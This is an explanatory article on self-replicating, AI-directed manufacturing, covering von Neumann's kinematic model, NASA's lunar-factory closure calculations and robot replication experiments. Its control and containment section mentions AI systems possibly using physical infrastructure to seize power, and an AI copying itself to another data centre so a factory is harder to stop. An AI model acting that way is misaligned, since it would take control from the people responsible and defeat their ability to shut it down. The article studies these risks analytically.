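# Control and containment of self-replicating manufacturing directed by AI

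## What a self-replicating factory is

A self-replicating factory is a set of machines that together can produce and assemble a working copy of the whole set. No complete self-replicating factory exists. Unlike a car plant, which cannot build its own replacement, a self-replicating factory would refine raw materials, shape them into parts, and assemble the parts into furnaces, machine tools, robots and computers like its own. The resulting second factory could then build a third. The first set of machines, from which all later copies descend, is called the seed.

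In 1956 the mathematician Edward F. Moore made the first known proposal for putting a self-replicating machine to practical use, in an article quoted in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines* (Freitas and Merkle, 2004). His "artificial living plant" would stand on a seashore and run on sunlight. It would draw nitrogen and oxygen from the air, magnesium, sodium and chlorine from the sea, and silicon from the beach. It would turn these into wires, gears, screws, relays, pipes and tanks, and assemble them into another plant. People would harvest some of the plants for their magnesium, much as they harvest cotton. Moore granted that an ordinary automatic factory would be a simpler way to make any one product, but its output stays constant, whereas the output of his plants would rise with their number. He wrote that people could not let the plants reproduce indefinitely, because the plants would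 fill the oceans and continents, and he suggested building in a tendency to migrate to set places for harvest.

Seventy years later, most work on physical replicators that also make goods is still at the stage of concepts and prototypes, according to *Self-Reproducing Machines* (Taylor and Dorin, 2020), the opening chapter of a history of the subject. AI has revived interest. *The Industrial Explosion* (2025), by the research group Forethought, argues that once AI-directed robots can do all physical work, they can also make more robots, and that there will be huge incentives, including military ones, to let them do so.

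### Von Neumann's kinematic model

People had earlier doubted that a machine could copy itself even in principle. *Advanced Automation for Space Missions* (Freitas and Gilbreath, 1982), the report of a NASA summer study on a self-replicating lunar factory, lists the usual objections. One was that machines can only make things simpler than themselves, as an assembly line makes cars that could not make another assembly line. Another was that a machine would need a description of itself. This description would be part of the machine, so it would have to include a description of the description, and so on without end. Others took reproduction to mean making something out of nothing. The mathematician John Kemeny replied in 1955 that human beings cannot do that either, and that an organism builds another like itself from the inert matter around it.

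The mathematician John von Neumann dealt with the objections about simplicity and endless description in lectures he gave in 1948 and 1949. He imagined a machine afloat in a reservoir with an unlimited supply of loose parts. It catches whatever bumps into it, tests what kind of part it is, and joins together the ones it needs. Arthur Burks edited the 1949 lectures after von Neumann's death and published them in von Neumann's *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966). He reconstructed a list of eight kinds of part from the notes and memories of people who had heard von Neumann speak. Four of them process signals. The rest are a rigid girder, a "muscle" that contracts, an organ that welds and an organ that cuts. The tests could be very simple. For example, a part that contracts when stimulated is a muscle. Burks called this the kinematic model because it deals with movement and contact and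 ignores force and energy.

The machine itself has four components:

- a constructor, A, which can build any machine out of the loose parts if it has a description of that machine;
- a copier, B, which duplicates any description without acting on it;
- a controller, C, which switches A and B on in the right order;
- an instruction tape that describes A, B and C. The tape is a chain of girders, on which an attached side girder stands for 1 and a missing one for 0.

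Von Neumann's *The General and Logical Theory of Automata* (1951), the published form of the 1948 lecture, describes the replication cycle. The controller, C, starts the constructor, A, which reads the tape and builds the offspring's constructor, copier and controller. C then starts the copier, B, which copies the parent's tape. C puts the copy into the offspring, then releases the offspring. If φ(X) is a tape that describes a machine X, the parent and offspring are both (A + B + C) + φ(A + B + C). In the 1949 version, B copies the tape before A builds, but the offspring is the same.

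A follows the instructions on the tape, while B copies its marks one by one without interpreting them. This avoids an infinite regress. Without B, A would have to build the new tape too, so the tape would need to contain a description of itself, which would need to contain another, and so on. The definition is not circular, because von Neumann specified A, B and C to work for any machine X, and only afterwards chose A + B + C as X.

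He also considered a tool that would inspect a machine and copy it directly, without a tape. But the parts of a machine connect in every direction, so it is hard to keep track of which ones the tool has already listed, whereas a chain is easy to follow from end to end. Living cells turned out to work in a similar way to his tape-based scheme. Freitas and Merkle compare the constructor to the ribosomes, which build proteins from genetic instructions, the copier to the enzyme that duplicates DNA, and the tape to DNA itself. Cells do have complexities that the scheme lacks.

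If the tape also describes another machine, D, each cycle produces a D along with the copy, so a replicator can make goods as well as more replicators. Von Neumann thought that machines can make only simpler machines until they reach a certain level of complexity, above which they can make machines at least as complex as themselves. He guessed that this threshold was in the millions of parts, but admitted that he had no good estimate.

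This settles a question of logic but leaves most of the engineering open. Von Neumann told his audience that by assuming ready-made parts he had "thrown half of the problem out the window", and perhaps the more important half. The choice of parts can make replication trivial. Freitas and Gilbreath's team, for example, imagined a robot that "reproduces" by inserting a fuse into another, otherwise finished robot. Taylor and Dorin add in *From Idea to Reality* that von Neumann's kinematic machine has no fuel supply and no means of maintaining itself. Nobody ever built the machine or even fully designed it. It is also more general than a factory needs to be. Freitas and Merkle cite the researcher Barry McMullin's remark that the power to build any machine is overkill for something that only has to copy itself. A factory only has to make the machines on its own list. How far it can do so is the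 problem of closure, which is the share of the materials, parts, energy and instructions for a copy of itself that a factory can supply.

### Production, replication, growth, evolution and repair

Freitas and Zachary (1981), reporting on work from the NASA study, distinguish five things a replicating system may do. They apply the terms to a "unit machine", the smallest system that can carry out its function and would lose it if divided further. In the examples on the right, the unit is an imaginary workshop.

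| Behaviour | What the unit machine does | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Production | Turns useful input into useful output and stays unchanged | The workshop makes pumps |
| Replication | Makes a complete physical copy of itself | The workshop makes a second workshop |
| Growth | Adds to its own mass by its own actions and keeps its original design | The workshop extends itself on the same plan |
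| Evolution | Becomes more complex in structure or function because it adds, removes or changes subunits | The workshop adds a chip-making line it never had |
| Repair | Works on itself without adding to the number of units, their designed mass or their complexity | The workshop replaces a worn bearing |

A design can emphasise one of these over the others. The lunar factory that Freitas and Zachary describe was designed mainly to grow. The seed would spread outward around a central computer to a planned adult size, and would build separate replicas only when there was a reason to send them elsewhere, such as exhausted ore. Growth of this kind leaves a single site to watch, whereas replication produces independent units that somebody has to find and switch off individually.

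Freitas and Zachary count deliberate redesign as "evolution", but many other writers use the word more narrowly. Taylor and Dorin call a replicator evolvable if its offspring inherit variations on which natural selection can act. Von Neumann wanted his machines to have that property. Engineers who want replicators to manufacture goods mostly regard it as a danger to design out, since the machines might develop abilities that nobody intended. An AI system that redesigned the next factory would be causing evolution in Freitas and Zachary's sense. The change would involve no random mutation, but the people responsible might not have chosen it either.

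### Robot, factory and economy

Forethought thinks that individual robots probably will not replicate themselves, because a real robot contains motors, bearings, wiring and chips, and making each of these takes equipment that no robot carries. Von Neumann's machine can build a copy of itself only because it gets finished parts from the reservoir. An array of machines spread over a set of factories could replicate as a whole, with machines making parts for machines that make parts for others. The furnace would supply metal for the lathe, and the lathe would turn parts for the furnace, but no machine would copy itself. The same holds inside the kinematic model, where neither the constructor nor the copier nor the controller can reproduce on its own.

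Robots that build robots do not by themselves amount to such a group. In 1980 the Japanese firm Fanuc announced a plant in which robots would make robots under some 100 human supervisors. In the table's terms, a plant like that is engaged in production, because it makes robots but other firms still have to build the next plant. Gershenson and Čejková (2021), in *Artificial life*, describe factories where robots construct other robots as entirely fictional, which is right about factories that copy themselves but too sweeping about plants like Fanuc's.

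A whole industrial economy, on the other hand, already replicates. Machines operated by people made nearly every machine tool, blast furnace and lorry now in use, and such machines also make the replacements and additions. Freitas and Zachary therefore conclude that a real system of machines can clearly make all the kinds of parts it contains, so long as the system is the general economy of the Earth. They remark that "manned machine economies can also self-replicate". People supply the labour, judgement and control in such an economy. Freitas and Zachary said nobody knew how small it could be and still sustain itself. That question remains open, as does whether it could run without people.

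### What it means for AI to direct the work

Freitas and Zachary use a scheme from the manufacturing researcher Merchant in which an automatic factory has seven functions: designing the product, planning production, forming parts, handling materials, assembling, inspecting, and keeping track of all the information. AI directs the work to the extent that AI systems make the decisions in these functions. In planning, AI would decide which parts to make, in what order and on which machines, and revise the plan when a delivery of ore is late. In machine control, it would turn the plan into movements of tools and arms, and correct those movements as a tool wears. It would also judge from sensor readings whether a part is good enough to use, and change the design when parts keep failing or a material runs short.

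A self-replicating factory doesn't need robots at the start. Forethought expects a first stage in which AI directs human workers, who might wear phones with cameras and microphones and receive real-time advice on each task. Fully autonomous robot factories would come later, as robots took over one kind of physical work after another. During the first stage, the replicating system still includes people, who can halt it by refusing to work.

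The AI can run on computers inside the factory or far away. For a lunar factory, Freitas and Zachary describe a range of arrangements, from an on-site computer that runs everything to one that only relays commands from workers on Earth. In between, the on-site computer handles routine tasks while people supervise. They also mention direction by computers on Earth that run expert systems under human supervision. A present-day equivalent would be a robot factory in a desert directed by an AI model in a data centre on another continent. The factory might make every physical part of a copy and still lack information closure, the ability to direct its own copying without instructions from outside. Someone could halt the copying by cutting the link. An on-site AI removes that dependence, but each independent copy of the factory then needs its own computers, which the parent has to make or import.

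Copying an AI's software is different from replicating a factory. Taylor and Dorin call reproduction in software logical self-reproduction and distinguish it from physical self-reproduction, which brings additional difficulties. Programs that copy themselves have existed for decades, and Freitas and Zachary could already cite examples in many programming languages. Such a program needs a computer that someone else has built and powered. If the AI that directs a factory copied itself to a second data centre, there would be two copies of the AI but still only one factory. The copying could still make the factory harder to stop, because shutting down the original data centre would no longer be enough.

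### Control and containment

A self-replicating factory is under control if people can change what it makes, limit how many copies it makes, and shut it down. It is contained if it cannot spread beyond the place or the inputs that people have permitted. A factory can be controlled without being contained, as when it obeys every order and its owner orders copies wherever there is ore. A factory that ignores an order to stop is out of control, but it may still be contained if it is on an island and relies on imported chips that nobody will sell it.

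Containment depends as much on the surroundings as on the machine. Taylor and Dorin point out that no system is truly self-reproducing, because copying always requires both a suitable structure and a suitable environment. Moore's seashore plant, if it worked as he described, could get what it needed along any sunny coast. A factory that needed deliveries of purified chemicals and spare parts could replicate only where it received them.

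Runaway replication is copying that continues against the wishes of the people responsible and that they cannot stop without unacceptable losses. Writers on the subject also worry about other dangers. Forethought worries that AI systems might use new physical infrastructure to seize power, which would be a failure of control. It also worries that a country leading in AI and robotics might quickly gain a decisive military advantage over the rest of the world. In that second case, the factories would do what their owners want, but everyone else would be unable to stop them. How likely either outcome is depends a good deal on physical facts: what a factory cannot make for itself and who supplies it, how closely the copies match the original after many generations, and whether the machines multiply faster than people can notice and act.

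## Closure, or how much of itself a factory can make

Most of the theory of closure comes from NASA's summer 1980 study of a lunar factory. *Feasibility*, the part of the study's report that covers closure, divides it into three kinds. A factory has matter closure if it can dig up, refine, shape and assemble matter in all the ways a copy requires. It has energy closure if it can supply enough energy, in the right form, to do that work. It has information closure if it can direct the copying. If any of these is incomplete, the factory can replicate only with outside help.

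A fully closed factory still takes in ore and sunlight, but it can make the equipment it uses to collect and convert them. A factory that runs on solar cells therefore has energy closure only if it can make the solar cells for its copy. In *Sustained Habitation Beyond Earth*, a study of space settlement from NASA's Jet Propulsion Laboratory, Turyshev (2026) counts some less obvious things as outside help: expertise on Earth, software checks, reference objects for calibrating instruments, and hidden stocks of consumables.

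Under the NASA team's three tests for a design, a factory must be able to make every kind of part it contains, make enough of each, and make them fast enough. *LMF Parts Fabrication Sector*, an appendix to the team's report, gives an example of the speed test. It assumes that the team's own factory has about a million parts with an average mass of 0.1 kg. To produce them all in a year, a single casting robot would have to prepare moulds for 100 parts every 52 minutes, or one part about every 30 seconds.

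Whether a design passes the speed test can depend on ordinary assumptions. Turyshev recalculated the output of an earlier published design for a small robotic industry in space, a 7.7-ton set of equipment with eight 3D printers. On the original figures, it makes 24.5 tons of parts a year, or its own mass in under four months. Turyshev then assumed that the printers ran at a fifth of their original speed and had power 40% of the time instead of 70%, and that a fifth of the parts were rejected. Output fell to 2.24 tons a year, so the set would need almost three and a half years to make its own mass. Its electronics would still come from Earth.

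### When the list of parts stops growing

Filling one gap in a factory's abilities tends to open others. If a factory cannot make ball bearings, the designers add a grinding machine. The grinder has a motor, abrasive wheels and sensors, and some of these may need further machines. *Feasibility* states that the list of parts the factory must make stops at some finite length if making each part adds, on average, less than one new part to the list. If the average is one or more, the list grows without limit and closure is impossible.

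The length of the parts list is the sum of a geometric series. Suppose a design starts with 1,000 kinds of part and each kind requires *m* new kinds on average. The first round adds 1,000*m* kinds, the next adds 1,000*m*², and the total is 1,000 ÷ (1 − *m*). With *m* at 0.5 the list ends at 2,000 kinds, with 0.9 at 10,000, and with 0.99 at 100,000. So a design can meet the condition and still be far too big to build. In practice *m* should fall as the list lengthens, because a new machine can use bolts, shafts and motors already on the list.

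Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro (1980) argued in *Self-replicating systems*, a NASA engineering memorandum, that the list must end. As *Feasibility* sets out their reasoning, taking apart every existing machine would leave a finite number of parts, many of them identical and many more in common categories such as shafts, motors and wiring. Making those parts would take a finite number of machine operations, fewer than the number of parts because some machines can make more than one kind. The number of machines is therefore also finite, and smaller than the number of operations. The same reasoning applies to materials, since one process often yields several, such as silicon and oxygen from the same rock.

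The conclusion holds but is weaker than it looks. The claim that there are fewer operations than parts is doubtful for parts like microchips, each of which goes through a great many operations. More importantly, the argument only sets an upper limit on the list, which is all the machinery on Earth. Von Tiesenhausen and Darbro wanted designers to get well below that limit by choosing a small set of standard parts and substituting them for other parts wherever possible.

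Turyshev states a condition on the amounts a factory makes, whereas the NASA team's condition concerns the kinds of things it makes. Let *x* list how much the factory makes of each class of product, and *d* how much it must have left over, including replacement equipment. Let *A* be a table of how much of each class the factory uses up in making one unit of each class. Production consumes *Ax*, so the factory needs (*I* − *A*)*x* ≥ *d*, where *I* is the identity matrix. A solution exists for any *d* if the spectral radius of *A* is below one, which means roughly that the inputs, the inputs needed to make those inputs, and so on, get smaller at each step. For example, if making a ton of steel wears out 0.2 tons of steel tools, the factory must make 1.25 tons for every ton it keeps. If making a ton wears out a ton or more, the factory can never have steel left over. Turyshev warns that meeting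 the condition is no evidence that the necessary processes exist.

Ordinary design methods do not suit this problem because the product is the factory itself. An engineer designing a car plant knows what the car looks like, but nobody knows exactly what a self-replicating factory contains until its design is complete. Foresight Institute's *Feynman's Path to Nanotech (part 3)* compares the work to solving a system of equations by repeated approximation. The NASA team's iterative procedure was to compare what the factory needs with what it can make, add machines to fill the gaps, and repeat, then go through the process again to remove unnecessary machines. Freitas and Merkle compare the problem to writing a sentence that lists how many of each letter it contains. Correcting the number of e's means writing a different number word, which changes the count of other letters.

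### The NASA lunar factory

The seed would unfold on the Moon into a disc 120 metres across. Five paving robots would lay its floor by melting soil into basalt slabs with focused sunlight, and mining robots would dig a pit around the edge and haul the soil to hoppers. Each half of the disc would have three sectors. The chemical sector would separate the soil into elements and reagents, mainly by dissolving it in hydrofluoric acid. The fabrication sector would turn these into parts and electronics, and the assembly sector would build them into machines that extend the factory outward. A roof of solar cells three or four metres up would supply power and spread as the factory grew.

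| Part of the factory | Estimated mass, tons | Estimated power |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Paving and mining robots, navigation beacons | 17.4 | up to about 20 kW |
| Chemical sector | 15.3 to 76.4 | 380 kW to 11 MW |
| Fabrication sector | 0.1 to 20 | under 1 kW to 345 kW |
| Assembly sector, with transport and repair robots | 6.1 to 7.2 | 56 to 76 kW |
| Central computer | 2.2 | 37 kW |
| Solar roof | 22 | supplies the rest |
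| Whole seed | 63 to 146 | 0.47 to 11.5 MW |

The team's working figure for power was 1.7 MW. It estimated that the computers would need about 16 billion bits (2 gigabytes) of processing capacity to run the factory and 272 billion bits (34 gigabytes) of memory to hold its description, less than many phones can store. The team thought these figures were probably too high, but it also assumed that control would be simple. The chemical sector, for example, would run on fixed programs. A large AI model would need much more hardware, which a factory with full closure would also have to make.

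The report calls these numbers "only crude estimates" and the design a proof of principle. The team chose the total of 100 tons rather than calculating it. NASA could foresee landing that much on the Moon, since it was about four Apollo payloads, and NASA's administrator had already used the figure in public. It also lay between earlier estimates of 15 to 107 tons for lunar factories that replicate only in part and 433 tons for a self-copying interstellar probe. The team chose the replication time of one year in much the same way. It then estimated each subsystem and found that the total was compatible with 100 tons. The estimates do not always agree. The parts appendix puts the chipmaking equipment alone at 7 tons, while the low estimate for the entire fabrication sector is 137 kg.

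Some of the equipment was already close to its minimum size. The team thought an acid plant would work in proportion to its size only down to about a ton, and the design contained two of 1.25 tons each. A much smaller seed would therefore need a different design, not just smaller machines.

### The extraction ratio

The team did its most exact work on chemical elements. The question was how much soil a factory has to process to get every element in its copy. Suppose the factory processes *R* kilograms of soil for each kilogram of product. If a fraction *I* of the soil is a given element, and the plant recovers a fraction *E* of what is there, the yield is *R* × *E* × *I* kilograms. If the element makes up a fraction *O* of the product, the factory has exactly enough when *R* × *E* × *I* = *O*. The extraction ratio for that element is therefore:

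*R* = *O* ÷ (*E* × *I*)

Hydrogen turned out to be the critical element. *LMF Chemical Processing Sector*, the appendix on refining, allots about 200 kg of it to a 100-ton factory, nearly all in process chemicals such as water, ammonia and sulphuric acid, so *O* = 0.002. Soil from the lunar maria, the dark plains on the Moon's near side, contains 54.8 parts per million of hydrogen, and the team assumed 93% recovery for every element. *R* is therefore 0.002 ÷ (0.93 × 0.0000548), or about 39. The factory would have to process about 3,900 tons of soil to get enough hydrogen for one copy of itself.

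The team assumed a plant that puts each batch of soil through all its processes in turn. Because every element comes from the same soil, the ratio for the whole factory is that of its scarcest element. If the plant had to dig fresh soil for each element, the factory's ratio would be the sum of the separate ratios.

Closure in this sense is the share of the copy's mass that the factory can supply at a chosen *R*. It is the sum of the contributions from all elements, where each element contributes *O* if there is enough of it and *R* × *E* × *I* if there is not. If *R* is only 10, the lunar factory gets 51 of the 200 kg of hydrogen it needs. Its refining depends on hydrogen, but this shortage lowers total closure by only 0.15 percentage points.

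The team ran the calculation for three compositions. It took two from statistics of American consumption, reasoning that the United States was the world's largest factory, and estimated the third for its own lunar design. The last column multiplies each ratio by 100 tons.

| Composition of the factory | Elements | *R* for full closure | Soil for a 100-ton copy, tons |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Lunar factory design | 18 | 45 | 4,500 |
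| "Demandite", the average non-fuel mineral resource used in 1968 | 28 | 1,631 | 163,100 |
| US industrial materials, 1972 to 1976 | 84 | 2,984 | 298,400 |

All three pass 90% closure at ratios between 2 and 14, or 200 to 1,400 tons of soil. The last few percent take ten to a thousand times as much, because the factory is still short of rare elements. The first few tons of soil supply the common elements that make up most of its mass. To get enough of the rare ones, it has to keep digging, and nearly everything it digs up is iron, silicon and oxygen it does not need.

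Changing a material can greatly reduce the extraction ratio a factory needs. Suppose wiring makes up 1% of a factory's mass. Mare soil contains 14.4 parts per million of copper, so copper wiring would need an extraction ratio of about 750. The soil is 6.8% aluminium, so the same mass of aluminium wiring, which the lunar design uses, would need a ratio of 0.16.

The team arrived at its 18 elements by working through the convergence problem by hand. It listed the elements needed for structures, ceramics, electronics and magnets, added the chemicals needed to produce them, and then checked the additions. Boron for microchips, for instance, added sulphuric acid, calcium chloride and chlorine to the list. The list stopped growing at 18 elements, 12 minerals and 11 further process chemicals. A plant that could extract all 84 industrial elements would also have closure, but the team estimated that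 such a plant would take 100 to 1,000 years to copy itself. Designs that extract only half a dozen elements have ratios of 1.1 to 1.7 and closure of no more than 60 to 90%.

Even with 18 elements, the design had little hydrogen to spare. The hydrogen budget allowed 5% for spills and other losses, and according to the appendix, a major leak could jeopardize the whole factory. The team's fallbacks included seeking out hydrogen-rich soil, accepting slower replication and importing small amounts from Earth. The team thought many designs would be cheaper if they stopped at 90 to 95% closure and imported the rest. All of this applies to average lunar soil. A factory beside an ocean on Earth would have ample hydrogen and could use ores in which the metals are already naturally concentrated.

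### From elements to working parts

The extraction ratio measures whether the atoms are available, not whether a factory can turn them into a working part. Silicon does well on this measure because it makes up a fifth of lunar soil by mass. But chips need extremely pure silicon, and according to the appendix on refining, the team had not thoroughly investigated the processes for getting it. Chips also need traces of boron, about 4 kg for a ton or more of chips. Nobody had identified the boron minerals on the Moon, so the team could not specify how to extract them. Turyshev makes the same point about metals, noting that the mixture produced by an experimental reactor for lunar soil is not yet an engineering alloy.

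The NASA team argued that closure was plausible for parts but did not prove it. A proof would have meant listing every screw, spring and gasket in the factory and showing that the factory could make each one in the right number within a year. The team reckoned that this would take tens of thousands of hours of work even for a simple system. Instead, it used a general list of machine parts, such as bolts, shafts, gears, pipes and seals, and argued that four processes could make most of them: plaster casting, vapour deposition, extrusion and laser machining. Industry at the time used about 300 processes. Plaster casting is accurate to about 0.1 mm on small parts but can be off by 2 mm over a metre, so the laser would have to do all the precise finishing. The general list does not cover microchips, which the team left to a separate study.

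Chips also show why closing a small gap can require a lot of extra machinery. Freitas and Merkle quote the engineer George Friedman, who pointed out that making a few ounces of microchips takes many tons of equipment. A factory that starts making its own chips removes those few ounces from its imports but adds many tons of precise machinery to what it must copy. This difficulty is separate from the scarcity of rare elements, and extra soil doesn't help with it.

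The share of its own mass that a factory can make is a poor measure of its independence. Turyshev writes that a factory that makes 99% of its mass locally "can remain completely dependent" on the last 1%, which may consist of electronics, seals or catalysts. Closure has to hold for each class of product separately, because surplus steel cannot replace a missing motor. The last 1% may also be the hardest to make. Freitas and Merkle describe a volunteer project to update the NASA design. Its technical leader aimed for 99% self-replication by weight and expected "the battle" over the remaining 1% to begin only then.

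The development plan in *Feasibility* accounts for this by making the inputs cruder at each stage. A robot would first assemble a copy of itself from finished parts, and the copy would have to do the same, to prove that it had inherited the ability. It would then assemble other products. After that it would receive only bars, sheets and ingots, so the system would have to make its own parts and the parts of the machines that make parts. In the last stage it would get only soil and ore. The team expected the last two stages to be much harder than the others.

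### The smallest self-sufficient machine economy

Nobody yet knows how much smaller than the world economy a self-sufficient machine economy could be. Some critics doubt that the world economy proves closure is possible, because it depends on people, who must reproduce for it to continue. Freitas and Merkle reply that a system that makes all of its own structure counts as self-replicating whether people or computers control it. That works as a definition, but removing the people would still require machines to replace their manual work and judgement, and the factory would have to make those machines too.

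Freitas and Merkle also cite Ford's River Rouge complex near Detroit, which achieved nearly complete closure in making cars about a century ago. It took in iron ore, coal, limestone and rubber and turned out cars. But the plant covered 1,100 acres and had 100 miles of internal railway, and the example does not show that it could make its own presses, furnaces and machine tools.

Those who expect a small answer mostly propose simplifying the factory's contents. *Self-sustaining living habitats in extraterrestrial environments* (2024) attributes much of the complexity of self-replicating probes to the insistence on full replication and the reliance on semiconductors. *Autonomous Restructuring of Asteroids into Rotating Space Stations* (2023) drops semiconductors for most of the work. Its helper machines would be mechanical automata made from asteroid rock with 18th- and 19th-century processes,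 because mechanical computers tolerate impure materials and looser dimensions. The study claims 100% closure, but only until the supplies from the original probe run out.

The engineer Alex Ellery limits himself to common rock-forming minerals and materials that can serve several purposes. In *Technosignatures of Self-Replicating Probes in the Solar System* (2025), he argues that a lunar system that recycles all its reagents could reach full physical closure if asteroid material were added. He would power it by nuclear fission, using lunar resources. The NASA team, by contrast, had rejected a nuclear plant for one of its designs, which might have needed gigawatts, because the plant would be too massive and too hard to replicate.

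The Foresight Institute thinks the published designs have made the problem look harder than it is. Most of them either assume complex ready-made parts, which leaves the machine little to do, or start from raw rock and fail because of the complexity. The institute sees room for a compact design in between. It suggests starting with a machine that builds up parts by deposition, a milling machine to finish them and a pair of manipulator arms, then seeing how close these come to making themselves. It also quotes Friedman, who considered replication easy compared with other things living systems do, and so asked, "where are all the SRSs?" (self-replicating systems).

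In *Nanotechnology, Self-Reproduction & Agile Manufacturing* (1994), the computer scientist Nick Szabo suggested that attempts to close the last 1% might open more gaps than they close, in which case a small replicator may not exist at all. He was writing about molecular machines, but he likened their network of operations to that of an industrial economy. He also suspected a trade-off between self-sufficiency and speed. Bacteria multiply quickly but depend on the food web around them, whereas lichens, perhaps the simplest self-sufficient replicators, grow slowly. He conceded that there was no good theory of the minimum complexity a replicator needs, so his argument casts doubt on small replicators without ruling them out.

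Shubov (2021), in *Guided Self Replicating Factory for Colonization of Solar System*, allows that a fully self-replicating factory might need trillions of experts and the resources of a civilisation spanning the Solar System. He offers no calculation for this. In practice, he proposes a factory that people operate and that gets its most complicated machinery from Earth.

The two sides are partly answering different questions. *The Next Evolution*, the closing chapter of Taylor and Dorin's history, points out that a replicator's minimum complexity depends on how much its environment does for it. A minimum size therefore makes sense only for a stated set of inputs, place and replication time. The case for simplification is strongest for elements, where the NASA team cut the extraction ratio from 2,984 to 45. Nobody has shown a comparable reduction for precision parts and electronics, which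 are the main subject of the sceptics' argument.

*Reframing AGI Confrontation with Off Earth Autonomy* (2026) argues that an AI system that could run robots and supply chains as well as human experts would not need full closure at the start. It could gradually rely less on human-controlled resources as its industry made more of what it used. Szabo expected automated design tools to find closed networks of operations that no human team could work out, and AI could also do much of the parts accounting that the NASA team had no time for. The physical work is harder to shorten. Shubov guesses that designing the systems that shape and assemble parts could take hundreds of thousands of expert-years of theory and experiment. An AI system would still have to run many of those experiments on real furnaces and machine tools.

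## What machines have copied so far

Most builders of replicators have worked only on assembly and, like von Neumann, assumed a supply of ready-made parts. A few have worked on making parts and left the assembly to people. Nobody has combined the two. Judging either kind of demonstration requires knowing how much of the work other people and factories had done before the machine started.

### The degree of self-replication

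The roboticist Chirikjian (2022), in *Entropy, Symmetry, and the Difficulty of Self-Replication*, proposes a number for this:

*degree of self-replication* = complexity of the whole machine ÷ complexity of the most complex part it receives

Suppose a robot consists of four identical modules of 50 simple pieces each, and we measure complexity by the number of pieces. If the robot copies itself by joining finished modules supplied to it, its degree is 200 ÷ 50, or 4. If it builds the same copy from 200 loose pieces, its degree is 200 ÷ 1, or 200.

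Chirikjian uses the most complex part rather than the average because a module with a microprocessor in it is already very complex before assembly begins. Adding a thousand plastic brackets to the same kit would lower the average and make the robot's task look harder than it was. Complexity can mean the number of solid pieces in a part, the energy or number of operations needed to make it, or the length of the program that directs its manufacture. Chirikjian doesn't choose among these, so degrees based on different measures can't be compared. He roughly estimates that the degree might be tens or hundreds for the machines people have built so far, and might be millions for a bacterium, counting amino acids, lipids and nucleotide bases as the parts.

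Joining finished modules is a much smaller achievement than making them. A motor module contains copper wire, magnets, gears, a circuit board and a chip. Producing it takes mines, refineries, wire mills, moulding machines and a chip plant, followed by assembly and testing. The robot that receives it only has to carry it to the right place, and magnets or guides in the module can correct an inaccurate placement. Chirikjian still considers this a difference of degree, not of kind, and thinks that a replicator that scooped up sand and cast its own parts could rival living things. But it would also have to copy its scooping and casting equipment, which is again the problem of closure.

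The formula does not account for whether the parts lie in neat rows or in a heap, which Chirikjian treats separately as entropy. It also does not account for whether a person is controlling the machine or whether the copy can make another copy. The demonstrations differ considerably on all three.

### Blocks and model trains

The first known physical replicator was a set of loose blocks that the geneticist Lionel Penrose and his son, the physicist Roger Penrose, described in 1957. As Freitas and Merkle explain, the blocks were cut from plywood or hard rubber in two shapes, A and B, and lay in a channel where they could slide but not pass each other. Shaking the channel made loose blocks collide but not link. If a hooked AB pair was among them, however, the collisions tilted other blocks into position to hook together as AB. A BA pair produced only BA pairs. The shaking supplied the energy,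 and each new pair could act as a seed as long as loose blocks remained.

Lionel Penrose later built a more elaborate replicator, a pair of linked columns that could move in two dimensions. Each column was a stack of five blocks with springs, levers, hooks and ratchets. When a loose column joined the pair, it released one of the two hooks holding the pair together and set a stop so that only one more column could join. The fourth column released the other hook, and the group split in the middle into two pairs. Moore, who had proposed the seashore plant, made his own set of the simpler blocks and found that they worked reasonably well.

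Penrose's parts were far simpler than a motor or a computer, and they met at random. But very little passed from parent to offspring. In the simplest version, it was a single bit, the choice between AB and BA. According to *From Idea to Reality*, the *Montreal Gazette* worried in 1958 that such work might lead to an artificial replicator that got "out of control". The blocks worked only among other blocks of the same design.

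In 1958 the chemist Homer Jacobson published an account of a replicator made from a model railway. Cars of two types circulated on an oval track with sidings. The seed was a pair of coupled cars on one siding. Its front car held the instructions in a mechanism inspired by punch cards, and its rear car detected passing cars and switched the points. Together they diverted one car of each type onto the next siding, which made a second pair. The instructions were already inside the supplied cars, so the seed did not have to copy them. Jacobson sketched a version that would copy the instructions as well but never built it. He called his railway and similar models "simple assemblies of complex parts", the reverse of living things.

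### Robots that assemble robots

Several research groups have since built robots that assemble other robots. If complexity simply adds up, each robot's degree of self-replication can be no higher than its number of parts, shown in the table. These numbers are well below Chirikjian's figures of tens or hundreds. Reaching his figures would require counting the work of assembly, or abilities that the parts have only in combination, as when gears form a transmission.

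| Robot | Parts in each copy | How the parts arrived | What directed the copying | Did a copy make a copy? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Johns Hopkins, 2002–03 | 4 | At known places on a marked floor | Program in the robot | Yes |
| Cornell cubes, 2005 | 4 | At feeding stations that people filled | Program in every cube | Still an aim in 2007 |
| MIT assembler, 2024 | 8 | One at a time, by hand | Central computer | Not demonstrated |
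| Columbia modules, 2026 | 3 or 5 | Scattered around the robot | A person at a control terminal | Not yet tested |

Jackrit Suthakorn, then a graduate student of Chirikjian's, built the Johns Hopkins robots. One, built in 2002, followed painted lines between three fixed stations, which fitted the chassis, the motors and tracks, and the gripper of its replica. A person controlled the robot remotely at each station, and making a copy took 45 to 75 minutes. The robot needed the stations to build a replica but did not copy them.

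Suthakorn's next robot worked without stations or an operator. Its four parts were a controller, a left tread, a right tread and a gripper with sensors. Freitas and Merkle list the procedure's 24 steps. The robot followed a line to a tread, gripped it, followed another line to the replica's controller and pushed the tread into place, then did the same with the other two parts. Magnets and shaped blocks helped to align the parts. A copy took 135 seconds to assemble. Suthakorn reported only slight errors in more than 20 trials and attributed them to badly placed parts. Twenty seconds after completion, the replica switched itself on, drove to the starting point and began the procedure again.

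Suthakorn reported that all the replicas could repeat the process, so this robot passed the NASA team's recommended test of inherited ability. Among these robots, it provides the best evidence of copying over more than one generation. However, the parts were about as complex as parts can be. No step in the procedure loads a program into the replica, so the supplied controller must already have contained one. Chirikjian's group then tried to simplify the inputs. In *Robotic self-replication* (2007), Lee and Chirikjian used six subsystems and argued for many simple parts instead of a few complex modules.

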